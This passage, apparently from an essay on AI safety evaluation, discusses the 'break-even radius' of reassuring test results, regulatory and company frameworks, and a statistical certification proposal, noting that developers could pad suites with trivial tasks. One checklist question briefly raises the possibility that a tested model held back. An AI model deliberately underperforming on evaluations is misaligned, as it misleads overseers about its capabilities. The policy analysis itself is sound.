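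5. What is the break-even radius, and how much does it change if a grader reverses the result of one task? Readers need it even when the developer defends a radius, because it shows how far that radius could be wrong.
6. Which cases does the claim exclude? The answer should cover kinds of task missing from the suite, tools the testers lacked, and the possibility that the model held back.

If a statement fails the first or last question, a precise radius won't rescue it.

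### What regulators and companies ask for

The error bars that the STREAM standard requires don't cover deployment, and neither do the two kinds of accuracy in the report that NIST summarized. The strong elicitation that the EU's Code of Practice requires would remove some causes of shift, but it wouldn't show how large the remaining shift is.

Company safety frameworks rarely include the figures a reader needs to judge a margin. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was 34%. The criteria include stating the probability and severity of harm the company will accept and building safety margins into its thresholds. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion for risk analysis and evaluation would still score only 39% in that area.

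Legislators are giving these documents legal weight anyway. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer committed in its framework to publishing the break-even radius for each reassuring result, a regulator would have something definite to check.

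*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) goes further and proposes statistical certification. It argues that the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention all call for evidence of safety without setting a numerical level of acceptable risk. Under the proposal, a public authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then compute an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if the bound was no higher than the limit.

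This division of labour partly answers the circularity objection, because the authority sets the assumptions before the developer computes the bound, but the certificate still depends on those assumptions. The certified rate no longer applies if deployment moves materially outside the tested range, and the proposal excludes hostile attacks. A break-even radius gives less assurance at the start, but readers can still compare it with the size of a shift discovered later.

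The statistics would also be difficult to apply to language models. The method makes small random changes to each input and records the highest confidence the model gives to a wrong answer. It assumes that these values follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation. Levy and Perl report that this assumption often fails for language models when the changes are typing errors. In one comparison, the estimates were still within about 0.2 percentage points of the exact values, but the formal guarantee no longer held. They suggest conformal prediction as a possible replacement.

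Their proof-of-concept example is an automatic braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours. The final step uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. Even if we treat the limit as one failure per billion images, achieving an error margin that small with 99% confidence would require about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> images. A direct test with no failures would need about 4.6 billion images.

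A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum break-even margin, such as that a 90% claim still hold after a tenfold rise in the share of alarming scores. With 300 tasks, this would allow at most two scores above 0.80, so the running example, which has three, would fail. But the developer could pass by adding 300 trivial tasks. With three alarming scores out of 600, the break-even point would double to a 15-fold rise, although the model would be just as dangerous. The regulator would therefore also have to control the choice of tasks.
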